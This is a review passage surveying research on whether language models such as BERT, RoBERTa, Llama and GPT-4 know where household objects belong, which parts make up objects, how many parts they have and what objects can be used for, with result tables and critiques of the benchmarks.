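General knowledge of where objects belong can even hinder a model. *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (Murata, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) simulated a house with one robot on each floor and had GPT-4 decide which robot should fetch each object. Some objects were in unusual places, such as toothpaste in the kitchen and a banana in the parents' bedroom.

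| Basis for the decision | All requests | Requests for oddly placed objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's common sense | 26 of 50 | 3 of 10 |
| Random choice | 28 of 50 | 6 of 10 |
| What the robots had seen in this house | 47 of 50 | 10 of 10 |

Ten requests are too few to show that common sense is worse than guessing. But GPT-4 made very few mistakes once it had a table of how likely each object was to be in each room of this particular house. The robots had compiled the table by visiting every room 30 times.

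A program can also learn a person's habits with little or no general knowledge. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) trained a small model from scratch for each user, on a few examples of how that user had arranged things. On an existing benchmark, it placed 59% of objects correctly, the same as an earlier system based on a large language model. Asking a language model only when the small model was unsure raised this to 61%.

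BERT can also learn where a particular owner wants things. In *TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022), a tidying robot describes an object's surroundings in sentences such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa", and a trained BERT classifier predicts whether the object is out of place. If the owner wants the alarm clock on the bedside table, the program generates sentences that put the clock there and elsewhere, and trains the classifier on them.

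#### Where a thing is now

A clean bowl is probably in a cabinet, and a dirty one is more likely to be on the table or in the sink. *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Dogan, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can use such details to find things. Owners often can't tell a robot where an object is. After watching a video tour of a cluttered home, ten people gave a robot the correct room and location for only 29 of 80 requested objects.

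For the main test, workers described 20 objects that could be in several places, such as forks, books and laptops. Dogan and colleagues removed any description that mentioned the location. The models then chose among seven rooms, first without asking any questions and again after asking up to two, such as whether the object was clean or what it was made of.

| Model | Room right at first guess | Right room in top three | First guess after questions |
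|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 83% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 78% | 73% |
| Small transformer trained on labelled photographs | 22% | 71% | 72% |

Random guessing would be right 14% of the time, or 43% with three guesses. The large models had therefore learned a good deal about where such objects usually are, but their first guess was right for only about half of them. The small transformer's results show how different the two problems are. It named the right room for 95% of the objects in photographs like those it was trained on, where it had a full list of each object's features. That fell to 22% when it had only a person's description of an object that might be anywhere in the house.

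## Do they know what is part of what?

A model can hardly get the relation between an object and a room backwards, since a kitchen can't stand in a fridge. Parts and wholes are easier to mix up, because both are objects and many parts have parts of their own. For example, a handle is part of a door, which is part of a car.

The property that matters here is antisymmetry. If $x$ is part of $y$, and they are different things, then $y$ is not part of $x$:

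$$P(x,y) \;\wedge\; x \neq y \;\Rightarrow\; \neg P(y,x)$$

Reversing a true sentence about parts, such as "The wheel is part of the car", makes it false, so reversal is a good way to check whether a model has learned more than an association between wheels and cars.

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, built their tests around antisymmetry because it holds for every kind of part. Transitivity, the rule that a part of a part is also part of the whole, is less reliable. A feather is part of a wing and a wing is part of a bird, so a feather is part of a bird. But although a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, it sounds wrong to call a branch part of a forest.

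### What counts as a part?

Test sentences usually contain "is part of" or "has", but neither phrase always refers to a part. "Mary has a son" doesn't mean that the son is a part of Mary. Proietti and Lenci point out that "the dog is part of the mammals" only means that the dog is a kind of mammal. If a model completes "A car has a ___" with "driver", the sentence is good English, but we learn little about whether the model knows the parts of a car.

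Linguists also disagree about what a part is. Some require a part to have natural boundaries and a function, which excludes a slice of cake, while others accept the slice. Optional parts, such as a sofa's footstool or a desk's keyboard drawer, are another problem. Whoever writes an answer key has to decide what counts as a part, and a model can lose points for sensible answers that the key excludes.

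### Naming a part or a whole

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same unfinished sentences. They asked for parts in six ways, such as "A building has a ___", and for wholes in seven, such as "A wall is a part of a ___". The answer key came largely from WordNet, and a model got a point if its first answer was anywhere in the key.

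BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3 all did much worse than people. People's first answers were right between 54% and 75% of the time for every relation except opposites, where they did even better. RoBERTa-Large was the best model at naming parts, getting about 25% right. The better of two Llama models was 12 percentage points behind it at naming parts, but 6 points ahead of the best BERT-type model at naming wholes. Even the smaller Llama has more than 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large.

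Cao and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that causal models can often state a fact in one direction but not the other. The set-up may also have put Llama at a disadvantage. The input to BERT and RoBERTa shows that exactly one token is missing and that the sentence ends after it. Llama receives only "A building has a" and could reasonably continue with "large". When the missing word was something similar to an answer, the top three words from the two Llama models included "in" and "but".

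The answer key was also incomplete. People and models both gave "university" as something a professor is part of, but the key didn't include it.

A more telling result is that the models confused relations with one another more than people did. After "A wall is a part of a", the words "building" and "house" should rank above "arch" and "partition", which are related to walls in other ways. Six relations give 30 such comparisons, each between the relation in the question and a different one. On a measure of how many of these an average respondent keeps apart, people scored 21.3, BERT-Base 7.5 and the larger Llama 12.3. The models often produced a word related to the first one, but in the wrong way. This fits with Henlein and Mehler's study, in which BERT-Large preferred "used by" between parts and wholes.

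Generative models have a clearer lead when the relation is in a text they can read. Zhang, Conia and Rago (2025), in *Meronymic Ontology Extraction via Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B to work out the parts of products from Amazon reviews, such as the strap of a watch. Another language model rated the extracted relations between 3.3 and 4.0 out of 5 for five products, compared with 2.5 to 3.4 for an older program based on BERT. However, this mainly tests how well a model reads, and the rating guide allowed properties of a product as well as its parts.

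### Turning the sentence round

Proietti and Lenci tested antisymmetry directly in the generative models Llama 2 7B, its chat version and GPT-4. They took their part-whole pairs from two sources, each with about 1,000 parts. One was a collection of features that people had listed for everyday things, such as a tail for a dog. The other was ConceptNet, whose parts tend to be more technical.

The researchers first asked the model, "Is the wheel a part of the car?" If it answered yes, they asked whether the car is a part of the wheel. A model counted as knowing the pair only if it answered both questions correctly. Requiring both matters because a model that always answers yes would get every first question right and every second one wrong.

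The models generally did very well on the first question. But on both questions together, the two Llama models scored around chance or far below it. Llama 2 7B did badly even though its instructions included five worked examples, two of which were reversed pairs with the answer "no". GPT-4 did much better, but it got only 69% of the ConceptNet pairs right in both directions. When it judged statements as true or false instead of answering questions, it scored 66%.

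It is hard to say how bad 69% is, because there is no human score for comparison and GPT-4 also fails the test if it rejects a doubtful pair from the database. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The models were much better at listing parts. Given an object's name, GPT-4 listed 14 parts on average and the Llama chat model listed 6, after some cleaning of the output. Proietti and Lenci checked the lists by hand and found that 92.9% of the chat model's parts were correct, as were 97.5% of the roughly 4,000 GPT-4 parts they checked. The mistakes included naming the Hagia Sophia as a part of a temple, when it is an example of one.

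Simple association can't easily explain these lists, because it would also produce drivers, garages and petrol for a car. To get 97.5% right, GPT-4 must be able to distinguish parts from other related things, at least when someone asks for a list.

Yet the models did not reliably recognise the parts they had listed. When Proietti and Lenci turned the lists into pairs of questions, GPT-4 answered both questions correctly for 81% of the parts it had listed. With statements to judge instead of questions, the figure was 75%. The Llama chat model failed on the large majority of the parts it had listed. So the models have some knowledge of the relation, but whether they use it depends heavily on the task.

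#### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

A model might know the answer but still answer the question wrongly. Proietti and Lenci therefore also compared the two Llama models' log probabilities for whole sentences, such as "The wheel is a part of the car" and "The car is a part of the wheel". The true sentence was more probable about 75% of the time. For random pairs of objects, such as a zebra and a table, neither order is right, and the models were close to 50%, as expected.

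Proietti and Lenci note that this is better than the Llama models' results on the questions, but the two scores have different baselines. Guessing gives 50% here and 25% when a model has to get two yes-or-no questions right.

A model could also reach 75% without knowing which parts go with which wholes. It may have learned only that words like "wheel" and "handle" often come before "is a part of" and words like "car" and "house" often come after it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) repeats a similar warning from earlier work that models can do well on tests of relations by memorising facts about individual words. The zebra and the table don't rule this out, because neither is a typical part. A better control would use real parts with the wrong wholes, such as a wheel and a bird. If the model preferred "The wheel is a part of the bird" to its reverse just as often, the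 75% would be evidence only that it can tell typical parts from typical wholes.

### Is there a "part of" direction?

Another way to look for the part-whole relation is to subtract one word's vector from another's. In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is similar to that between "king" and "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender. If there were also a general direction for parts, the difference between "car" and "wheel" should be similar to that between "bird" and "wing".

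Proietti and Lenci looked for such a direction in the two Llama models. They used the fixed vectors that the models store for each token at the input and the output, after rescaling them to remove correlations between the dimensions. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each pair, subtract the whole's vector from the part's.
2. Leave one pair out and average the differences for all the others. This average is the candidate direction, $d$.
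3. Multiply the left-out pair's difference by the direction:

$$(v_{\text{part}} - v_{\text{whole}}) \cdot d$$

A positive score means that the left-out pair points roughly the same way as the rest. Random pairs averaged zero. Depending on the model and the set of vectors, 69% to 73% of the real pairs had positive scores, but only 10% to 14% scored higher than the highest random pair. The real pairs therefore tend to point the same way, but only weakly.

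The results were much clearer within a single category. The table shows the average products for the chat model's output vectors, with a separate direction for each of four categories:

| Pairs tested | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

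Proietti and Lenci conclude that the models represent parts of vehicles and parts of birds separately and have no general concept of a part. But there is a simpler explanation for some of the high numbers. The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so many pairs share a vehicle. For example, the vector for "car" is subtracted from both "wheel" and "door", so the two differences would point in similar directions even if wheels and doors had nothing to do with cars. One could test this by replacing the parts with random words.

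The test also covers only the stored vectors, which are the same in every sentence. Llama could still compute the relation in the layers between input and output.

#### Contextualised vectors and ModernBERT

A newer study does use contextualised vectors, including ModernBERT's. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, took nouns from real sentences in which annotators had marked each word's meaning. They trained a probing classifier to say how two nouns are related, with a separate matrix $W_r$ for each relation $r$:

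$$\text{score}_r(w,v) = e_w^{\top}\, W_r\, e_v$$

Here $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the two words' vectors. Unlike the cosine, this score can change when the words swap places, so the classifier can in principle learn the direction of the relation. It chose among six relations and "unrelated", and none of the test words appeared in its training data.

The table shows two results for wholes and parts. The first, the F1 score, is high only if the classifier finds most of the pairs in a relation and rarely applies the label wrongly. The second is the share of pairs that the classifier labelled correctly in both orders. Cao and colleagues subtracted from each result the score of the same kind of classifier trained on random vectors.

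| Vectors from | F1, wholes / parts | Right in both orders, wholes / parts |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (static) | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| ModernBERT-Large | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| LLaDA 8B | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.07 / 0.07 |

LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which produces text by filling in masked words over several steps. The classifier got little information about direction from any of the four models. Its highest score, with Llama 3.1, was only 0.07 above its score with random vectors.

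The models may still have the information despite these low scores. The classifier had only about 350 pairs of word meanings each for parts and wholes, including those set aside for testing. It had about ten times as many for relations between a kind and a more general kind, such as robin and bird, and there it did better, scoring 0.18 for Llama 3.1 and 0.12 for ModernBERT in one direction. More examples of parts might have helped. The classifier could also only find fairly simple, linear relations.

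### How the parts fit together

Frying an egg requires knowing that the shell is on the outside, not just that an egg has a yolk and a shell. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) tested this kind of knowledge in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* with a dataset called ParRoT. They had online workers draw three sketches of how the parts fit together for each of 100 everyday things. The sketches used relations such as "above", "surrounds" and "connects", and yielded 11,720 statements to judge as true or false.

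Gu and colleagues tested Macaw-11B, a question-answering model based on T5, and a version of GPT-3, so these results again concern larger generative models. GPT-3 was right about 53.8% of the statements and Macaw about 59.5%. Since 59% of the statements are true, a program that always answered "true" would have done about as well as Macaw and better than GPT-3.

The models also contradicted themselves. GPT-3 labelled it true both that the yolk surrounds the shell and that the shell surrounds the yolk. For relations that can't hold both ways, when Macaw labelled a statement true, it also labelled the reverse true 65% of the time. For GPT-3 the figure was 23%. Both rates are higher than the shares of all possible statements that the models labelled true (58% for Macaw and 13% for GPT-3), so labelling a statement true evidently didn't make them less likely to label its reverse true. We would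 expect this if they were mostly detecting whether the two parts go together.

Gu and colleagues then added a program that makes the answers consistent. It starts from the model's confidence in each statement and looks for the set of answers that fits these confidences best without breaking four rules:

- If $x$ is next to $y$, then $y$ is next to $x$.
- If $x$ is above $y$, then $y$ is not above $x$.
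- If $x$ is above $y$, then $y$ is below $x$.
- If $x$ is above $y$ and $y$ is above $z$, then $x$ is above $z$.

With this program, GPT-3's accuracy rose to 70.3% and Macaw's to 79.3%, without any further training.

The gain is this large partly because of how the test works. The workers drew only 2,752 relations, and Gu and colleagues used the same rules to derive the rest of the answer key. If a worker drew the trunk of a tree above its roots, the key also includes that the roots are below the trunk, that the roots are not above the trunk and that the trunk is not below the roots. GPT-3 answered no to both the trunk being above the roots and the trunk being below them, so it got one right and one wrong. Once the answers have to be consistent, a model tends to get the whole group right or the whole group wrong. The higher scores therefore suggest that the models' confidences favoured the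 right arrangement more often than not, even though their separate answers were barely better than guessing.

### Counting parts

The best-known test of whether BERT can count parts is NumerSense, which Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Birds have four legs?!* They hid the number in sentences like "A bird usually has two legs" and had the models rank 12 number words, from "no" to "ten". They also made a harder version by adding adjectives. In one example, BERT's answer changed from "four" to "two" when "wheels" was replaced with "round wheels".

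| | Original sentences | With the harder sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 32.0% | 25.2% |
| BERT-Large | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 36.0% | 28.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| BERT-Large, after extra training | 50.0% | 43.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large, after extra training | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| People, without looking anything up | 89.7% | 88.3% |

The extra training used about 10,500 other sentences containing numbers. It helped, but both models remained far behind people.

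BERT-Large predicts that a bird has four legs, apparently because it has learned to associate "four" with "legs" and the animal often has too little effect to change the prediction. When Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the first blank of "a ___ usually has ___ legs", BERT-Large gave "four" an average probability of 39% and "two" only 18%.

NumerSense tests more than knowledge of parts. Everyday objects account for 35% of the sentences and biology for 14%, while others are about things like the number of days in a week. A model can also know that birds have legs without knowing how many, so a low score doesn't show that BERT lacks knowledge of parts in general.

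Newer models that can also process images sometimes make the opposite mistake and rely too much on the usual number. In an example from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), GPT-4.1 and o3 were shown a picture of a lion with five legs, counted them one by one and arrived at four. That may mean that they know how many legs a lion has. But BERT-Large tends to answer "four" for legs in general, so the lion example doesn't show whether the newer models know the number for each animal. Spiders would be a better test, because a model that ignores a picture of a spider with the wrong number of legs and answers "eight" must at least have learned something about spiders. *HoloCount* (2026), a collection of counting tasks, lists spiders among the animals for such pictures.

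## Do they know what things are used for?

Knowing what people do with an object, such as a knife, can mean at least three things. The first is knowing what people commonly do with it. People pick up knives, sharpen them and put them away, so these verbs often appear with the word "knife". The second is knowing what it was made for, which is cutting. The third is knowing what else it can be used for. Someone who has lost their screwdriver can turn a screw with a knife, because the blade is thin and rigid.

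We can call these an object's usual verbs, its function and its affordances. Strictly speaking, an affordance is any action that an object's shape or material makes possible, even if nobody intended it. But researchers often use the word for usual verbs and functions too, so we have to check what each test measures.

### Usual verbs

Linguists call a verb's tendency to go with certain nouns its selectional preference. "Eat", for example, usually takes food as its object and people or animals as its subject. This is the closest of the three kinds of knowledge to what training on text rewards, because knowing what people eat helps a model fill the gap in "She ate the ___". Such sentences are very common, and the verb is usually only a few words from its object. By contrast, people rarely write about unusual uses, such as turning a screw with a knife.

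All 13 models scored between 0.62 and 0.71 on Henlein and Mehler's test of actions, but the test mostly measures knowledge of which verbs usually go with which objects, so a model can do well without knowing what role the object plays. According to *Multiplex Word Embeddings for Selectional Preference Acquisition* (2020), BERT strongly connects "eat" with "food" but doesn't know whether food is more plausible as the eater or as the thing eaten. The same problem arises with tools. In "She cut the bread with a knife", both "bread" and "knife" go with "cut", but only the knife is for cutting.

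BERT can at least go beyond the verb-object pairs it has seen. *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) describes an experiment in which BERT received extra training on 12 short sentences that paired verbs with objects. Its predictions also changed for pairs not in those sentences, in line with the indirect evidence the sentences provided. This ability is useful because no text contains every sensible pair.

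However, some actions are possible without being usual. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) distinguishes tests of selectional preference from tests of plausibility, which put more weight on events that are unusual but could happen. A model that had learned only the usual verbs would assign similarly low probabilities to turning a screw with a knife and turning it with a sponge, although only the knife could work.

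### What a tool is for

Recipes are a good source of information about what tools are used for, since they often specify the tool for a task. Databases like ConceptNet contain only a limited amount of this information, and much more for some areas than for others. In *Extraction of Common-Sense Relations from Procedural Task Instructions using BERT*, Losing, Fischer and Deigmöller (2021) extracted it from large recipe collections and compared it with ConceptNet's contents. They wanted it for robots, because a robot has far fewer options to consider when planning a task if it knows what each tool can do.

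Losing and colleagues scored the results using WordNet to match specific terms with more general ones, so a recipe's "paring knife" could count as a match for "knife" in the answer key. In this set-up, BERT receives the recipe as input. The comparison therefore tests how well BERT can find functions that a text mentions, and provides little evidence about whether it had already learned them in training.

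On SenseLAMA, a test of what BERT has learned, BERT-Large's first guess at an object's use was right at most 7.4% of the time, but it had to choose from thousands of candidates. In *Use Defines Possibilities*, Shichman, Bonial and colleagues (2023) gave DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, only two or three options. They had in mind disaster-relief robots, which have to pick a suitable object from the few in view.

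In the first task, the options had different functions. For "I need to see from higher up, so I'm going up the ___", DistilBERT had to choose between a ladder, a cushion and a tomato. It was right in 81.5% of 608 sentences, which covered 183 objects and 65 functions. In the second task, both options had the same function but only one fitted the situation. For example, someone who wants to get their legs in shape on the way to school should take a bicycle, not a boat. DistilBERT got 79.7% of these 236 sentences right.

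Shichman and colleagues were surprised that the second task wasn't harder, but guessing gives 50% in the second task and only 33% in the first. If DistilBERT knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 72% of the answers in the first task and 59% in the second. The researchers point out that it may have chosen the bicycle only because "legs" appears more often with "bicycle" than with "boat".

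Accuracy on the first task also depended on the wrong options. When Shichman and colleagues replaced the hand-picked ones with the objects whose vectors were closest to the right answer's, accuracy fell to 62.2%. With the 26th and 36th closest objects, it was 81.5% again. DistilBERT is evidently good at ruling out a tomato as something to climb, but makes more errors when the options come from the same area of life. Some of these errors may be reasonable, because the closest objects often had similar functions, such as carrying and containing.

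### From actions to properties

If we can plug something in, it probably uses electricity, and if we can pour coffee into it, it holds liquid. People easily make such inferences between actions and properties but rarely write them down. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) tests whether BERT can make them too.

Forbes and colleagues collected two sets of data from online workers. For the first, workers saw only the names of 514 objects and judged whether each had each of 50 properties, such as being squishy, expensive or decorative. For the second, workers judged the same properties for 1,024 objects of 80 kinds, shown in 220 photographs. From a list of 504 verbs, they also chose the three to five actions that came to mind first for each pictured object. Forbes and colleagues call these actions affordances, but they are closer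 to the verbs people usually associate with the object.

The models had to decide whether two things go together:

- An object and a property, such as "accordion" and "squishy".
- An object and an action, such as "boots" and "lace up". Forbes and colleagues combined the three most popular actions for each object with three others, which they counted as wrong.
- An action and a property, such as "lace up" and "squishy". Nobody had labelled these pairs directly, so Forbes and colleagues used the objects to connect actions with properties.

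BERT received each pair in a sentence, such as "An accordion is squishy", and Forbes and colleagues trained the whole model on labelled examples. With GloVe and ELMo, they trained only a small network on top of the vectors. For the photographs, the test objects belonged to 16 kinds that were not in the training data. An expert judged 50 random test items for each task, without seeing the photographs. The table gives F1 scores for the photograph data, with all decisions pooled:

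| | Object and property | Object and action | Action and property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| GloVe | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| ELMo | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Human expert | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

On the data without photographs, BERT scored 0.74 for properties, compared with 0.67 for the expert. Forbes and colleagues conclude that the models are good at guessing an object's properties and actions but can't infer one from the other.

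For actions, BERT scored only 0.06 higher than a method that ignores the object. This "most common answer" method accepts an action if it was usually right in the training data, and it scored 0.82, more than the human expert. So a model could do well mainly by learning that workers often choose actions like "pick up". The paper's text reports no significant differences between the models on this task, while its table marks BERT as significantly better than ELMo but not than GloVe.

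The failure to connect actions with properties is also less clear than it looks, because BERT's score of 0.37 is close to the expert's 0.40. Even people can't tell whether an object is expensive from the fact that someone can pick it up. Forbes and colleagues emphasise a different measure, which scores each property separately and averages the scores with equal weight. On this measure, the expert got 0.67, random guessing 0.26 and BERT 0.25. But the expert judged only 50 items and there are 50 properties, so many of the expert's scores for individual properties are presumably based on one item or none. The true gap between BERT and people could be much smaller or larger than this.

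BERT got most properties either completely right or completely wrong. It did best on functional properties, such as being used for cooking, and was generally worse on perceptual ones, such as being smooth. This makes sense, because verbs like "see" and "feel" go with almost anything, so they reveal little about an object.

Forbes and colleagues also found no clear link between how common a word is and how well BERT did on it. They take this as a sign that only new designs, not more data, will let models reason about the physical world. That is a big conclusion to draw from one model. The frequency of "smooth" is a poor measure of how often texts connect smoothness with particular actions, and a model would need to learn from those connections.

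### Breaking, rolling and bouncing

*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) tests affordances more directly, without training the model on the task. It has 18,736 multiple-choice questions generated from 14 templates. In one template, someone drops four objects from a balcony, such as a coin, a pen, a pillow and a glass, and the model must complete "The ___ is most likely to break" with one of them. Each of six affordances has 2,400 questions, which draw on five objects or materials that have the affordance and five that don't.

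| Model | Stack | Roll | Grasp | Break | Slide | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 21.3% | 19.2% | 26.7% | 19.5% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 34.5% | 19.3% | 25.4% | 45.0% | 20.9% | 11.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 22.7% | 22.2% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 22.7% | 25.5% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 31.1% | 36.3% | 29.4% | 26.7% | 23.7% | 20.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, so most of these scores are no better than chance. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call the questions trivial for humans, though they didn't have people answer them. They did ask nine people to check which objects have each affordance, and agreement was 94.6%.

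The models had trouble with the form of the questions as well as the content, and tended to choose the first or last object mentioned. Averaged across model types, accuracy was 40% when the right answer came last, but only 9% when it came third. A model that has learned that glass is fragile could still fail because of where the right answer appears.

Half of the questions ask for the opposite, such as which object is least likely to break. For breaking, RoBERTa-Base's accuracy differed by 89.6 percentage points between the "most" and "least" versions. Since its overall score was 45%, it must have got about 90% right in one version and almost none in the other. A model that ignored the words "most" and "least" and always picked a fragile object would get this result. The "most" version has one fragile object and three sturdy ones, so the model would be right, but the "least" version has three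 fragile objects and one sturdy one, so it would be wrong.

So RoBERTa-Base separated the fragile objects from the sturdy ones almost perfectly, which its score of 45% doesn't show. It may have associated "glass" and "egg" with "break", or preferred those words for some other reason. Either way, it didn't use this distinction to answer the question, much as BERT-Large often gave the same answer with and without "not".

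Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that models need experience of the world to reason about it, and that more text will bring only marginal improvements. But one model in their own results, UnifiedQA, is a partial counterexample. This text-only model, with three billion parameters and extra training on question answering, got 81.4% on questions about breaking but was still at chance on grasping and bouncing.

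### Drying your feet with a shirt

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested models on 18 scenarios that Glenberg and Robertson had written for a 2000 study. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and needs something to dry his feet. A towel is the obvious choice and a shirt would do, but his glasses wouldn't. Glenberg and Robertson chose the objects so that the shirt and the glasses were equally unrelated to the rest of the story, as measured by an early kind of static word vector. A model therefore can't easily tell them apart just by knowing which words go together.

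Jones and colleagues measured how unexpected each object was to a model, using its surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. If a model is sensitive to affordances, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt" in "He used his ___ to dry his feet".

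GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) showed this difference (p = 0.003), but BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large did not. RoBERTa-Large's surprisal did differ between the towel and the shirt, which suggests that its surprisal reflected how closely the words are related rather than whether the object would work.

With only 18 scenarios, the test could have missed a small effect in BERT. In a second experiment, 123 students rated how sensible the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7. BERT's surprisal helped slightly to predict their ratings of the shirt and glasses versions (p = 0.029), which is a hint of such an effect. GPT-3's surprisal was a better predictor and explained 13% of the variation in those ratings, while whether the object would work explained 34%.

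Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 did better because of its size and the amount of text it was trained on. If so, some affordances can be learned from text, though far from all those that people know. They also mention an earlier model that combined word statistics with people's descriptions of what objects are like. In these scenarios, it ranked towel, shirt and glasses in the same order as people did, so the missing information may be perceptual.

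### Do the failures persist?

BERT and RoBERTa still did poorly in a larger test, mostly of ordinary actions. For *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), trained workers judged which of 15 actions, such as lifting, throwing and sitting on, people can perform on an object mentioned in a sentence. The test had 2,368 combinations of sentence and object. A model got a point for each possible action it rated above all the impossible ones. BERT-Large scored 46% and RoBERTa-Large 55%. In a small separate check, people judged about 88% of cases correctly.

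One error suggests that the models rely on associations between words. Versions of RoBERTa and another model, BART, had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These versions sometimes confused objects with similar names. For "table salt", the top answer was that it is used for sitting on, apparently because of the word "table".

But BERT and RoBERTa also had to fill the gap in an awkward phrase, "can be used for ___ by human". After training on just 124 examples, which covered the same 15 actions, RoBERTa-Large's score rose to 77% and BERT-Large's to 58%. RoBERTa may therefore have known more than its first score suggests.

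GPT-3.5 scored 41% and Llama-3-8B 36%, but these figures aren't comparable with BERT's. Both models answered yes or no for each action, and a single wrong yes lost them all the points for that object's possible actions. On PROST, where the scoring is simpler, Adak and colleagues also measured 36% for Llama-3-8B, which is better than chance but still poor.

Larger models have made much more progress with unusual uses. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) gave people and models 20 tasks to solve without the usual tool. For example, to sweep the floor without a broom, they could choose laundry detergent, a bucket, a wig or something irrelevant. The wig is right because its hair can work like bristles. The detergent and the bucket are there to mislead anyone who chooses by association. A harder version has nine options.

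| | Four options | Four options, judging each in turn | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | – | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 81.0% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 55.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 52.3% | 35.3% |

When GPT-4o had to assess each option before choosing, it did about as well as people. GPT-3.5 often identified the relevant property but couldn't apply it to a new purpose. For example, it rejected a swimming cap for carrying water because the cap is meant to keep water out. GPT-4o still made some errors. To cut a cucumber without a knife, 80% of people chose a ruler, but both GPT models usually chose a peeler, on the grounds that a ruler wasn't sharp enough.

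These results weaken the claim that models can't work out new uses without physical experience. They don't show that text alone is enough, because the training data for models like GPT-4o also included images.

Inferring from an object's properties which actions it allows was BERT's weak point in Forbes and colleagues' study, and it remains difficult even for much larger models. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with a game of twenty questions. The model is given eight possible actions, such as piercing or conducting heat, and has to identify the one that a hidden object allows. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but it is never told what the object is.

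Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models, won 45.9% of the games, and GPT-5 won 35.5%. Five people averaged 64.2%, and guessing would win 12.5%. When the models had the object's name and only needed to choose the action, they were right between 54.6% and 75.6% of the time. Like BERT, they were better at going from an object to its actions than at working out the actions from its properties.

Part of the difficulty was asking good questions. After about five, the models' questions hardly narrowed down the options. Even a program that always picked the question expected to narrow the options most won only 51.2% of the games, so 45.9% is a better result than it may seem.

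The models also seem to have used the answers they got. Jiang and colleagues changed the properties of the objects in 30 games, for example by making a blade soft and flexible, which changed the correct action. On average, the four models they tested did about as well as before, and they rarely chose the action that suited the normal object. When the models won a game, they could name the hidden object only about 4% to 9% of the time. This suggests that they can, to some extent, infer actions from properties without first guessing the object and recalling its uses.

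Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are no longer the strongest models, so the gap between models and people may have shrunk since these tests. None of the tests included ModernBERT or other encoders from the same period, so it is still unknown whether newer encoders have narrowed the gap.

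## Do they know more than static word vectors?

Static vectors such as GloVe and fastText are much simpler than BERT and take far less computation to train, so BERT should capture more knowledge to justify the added complexity. The results so far are mixed. GloVe beat BERT on parts in Henlein and Mehler's study and matched RoBERTa at ranking rooms in Housekeep, but BERT beat GloVe when Forbes and colleagues tested objects' properties. Two groups of researchers compared BERT with static vectors across dozens of relations and reached opposite conclusions.

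### Judging new pairs with BERT

In *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT*, Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2020) gave BERT example word pairs that share a relation and tested whether it could recognise other pairs with the same relation. After seeing Paris–France and Tokyo–Japan, it should accept Rome–Italy but reject Rome–France.

They had noticed that small changes of wording affect BERT's answers. Adding or leaving out "often" in "Recessions are caused by" was enough to switch its answer between "inflation" and "stress". So they had a program look for good test sentences:

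1. The program searches Wikipedia for sentences that mention both words of a known pair, at most 15 words apart.
2. It checks whether each sentence also works for the other known pairs. "Paris is the capital of France" does, but "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, France" doesn't. The program keeps the 100 sentences in which BERT most often has the missing word among its top guesses.
3. It puts right and wrong pairs into these sentences and fine-tunes BERT-Large, with an added output layer, to tell them apart. The wrong pairs are known pairs in reverse order or words from two different pairs.
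4. For a new pair, BERT judges all 100 sentences, and the most confident verdict decides.

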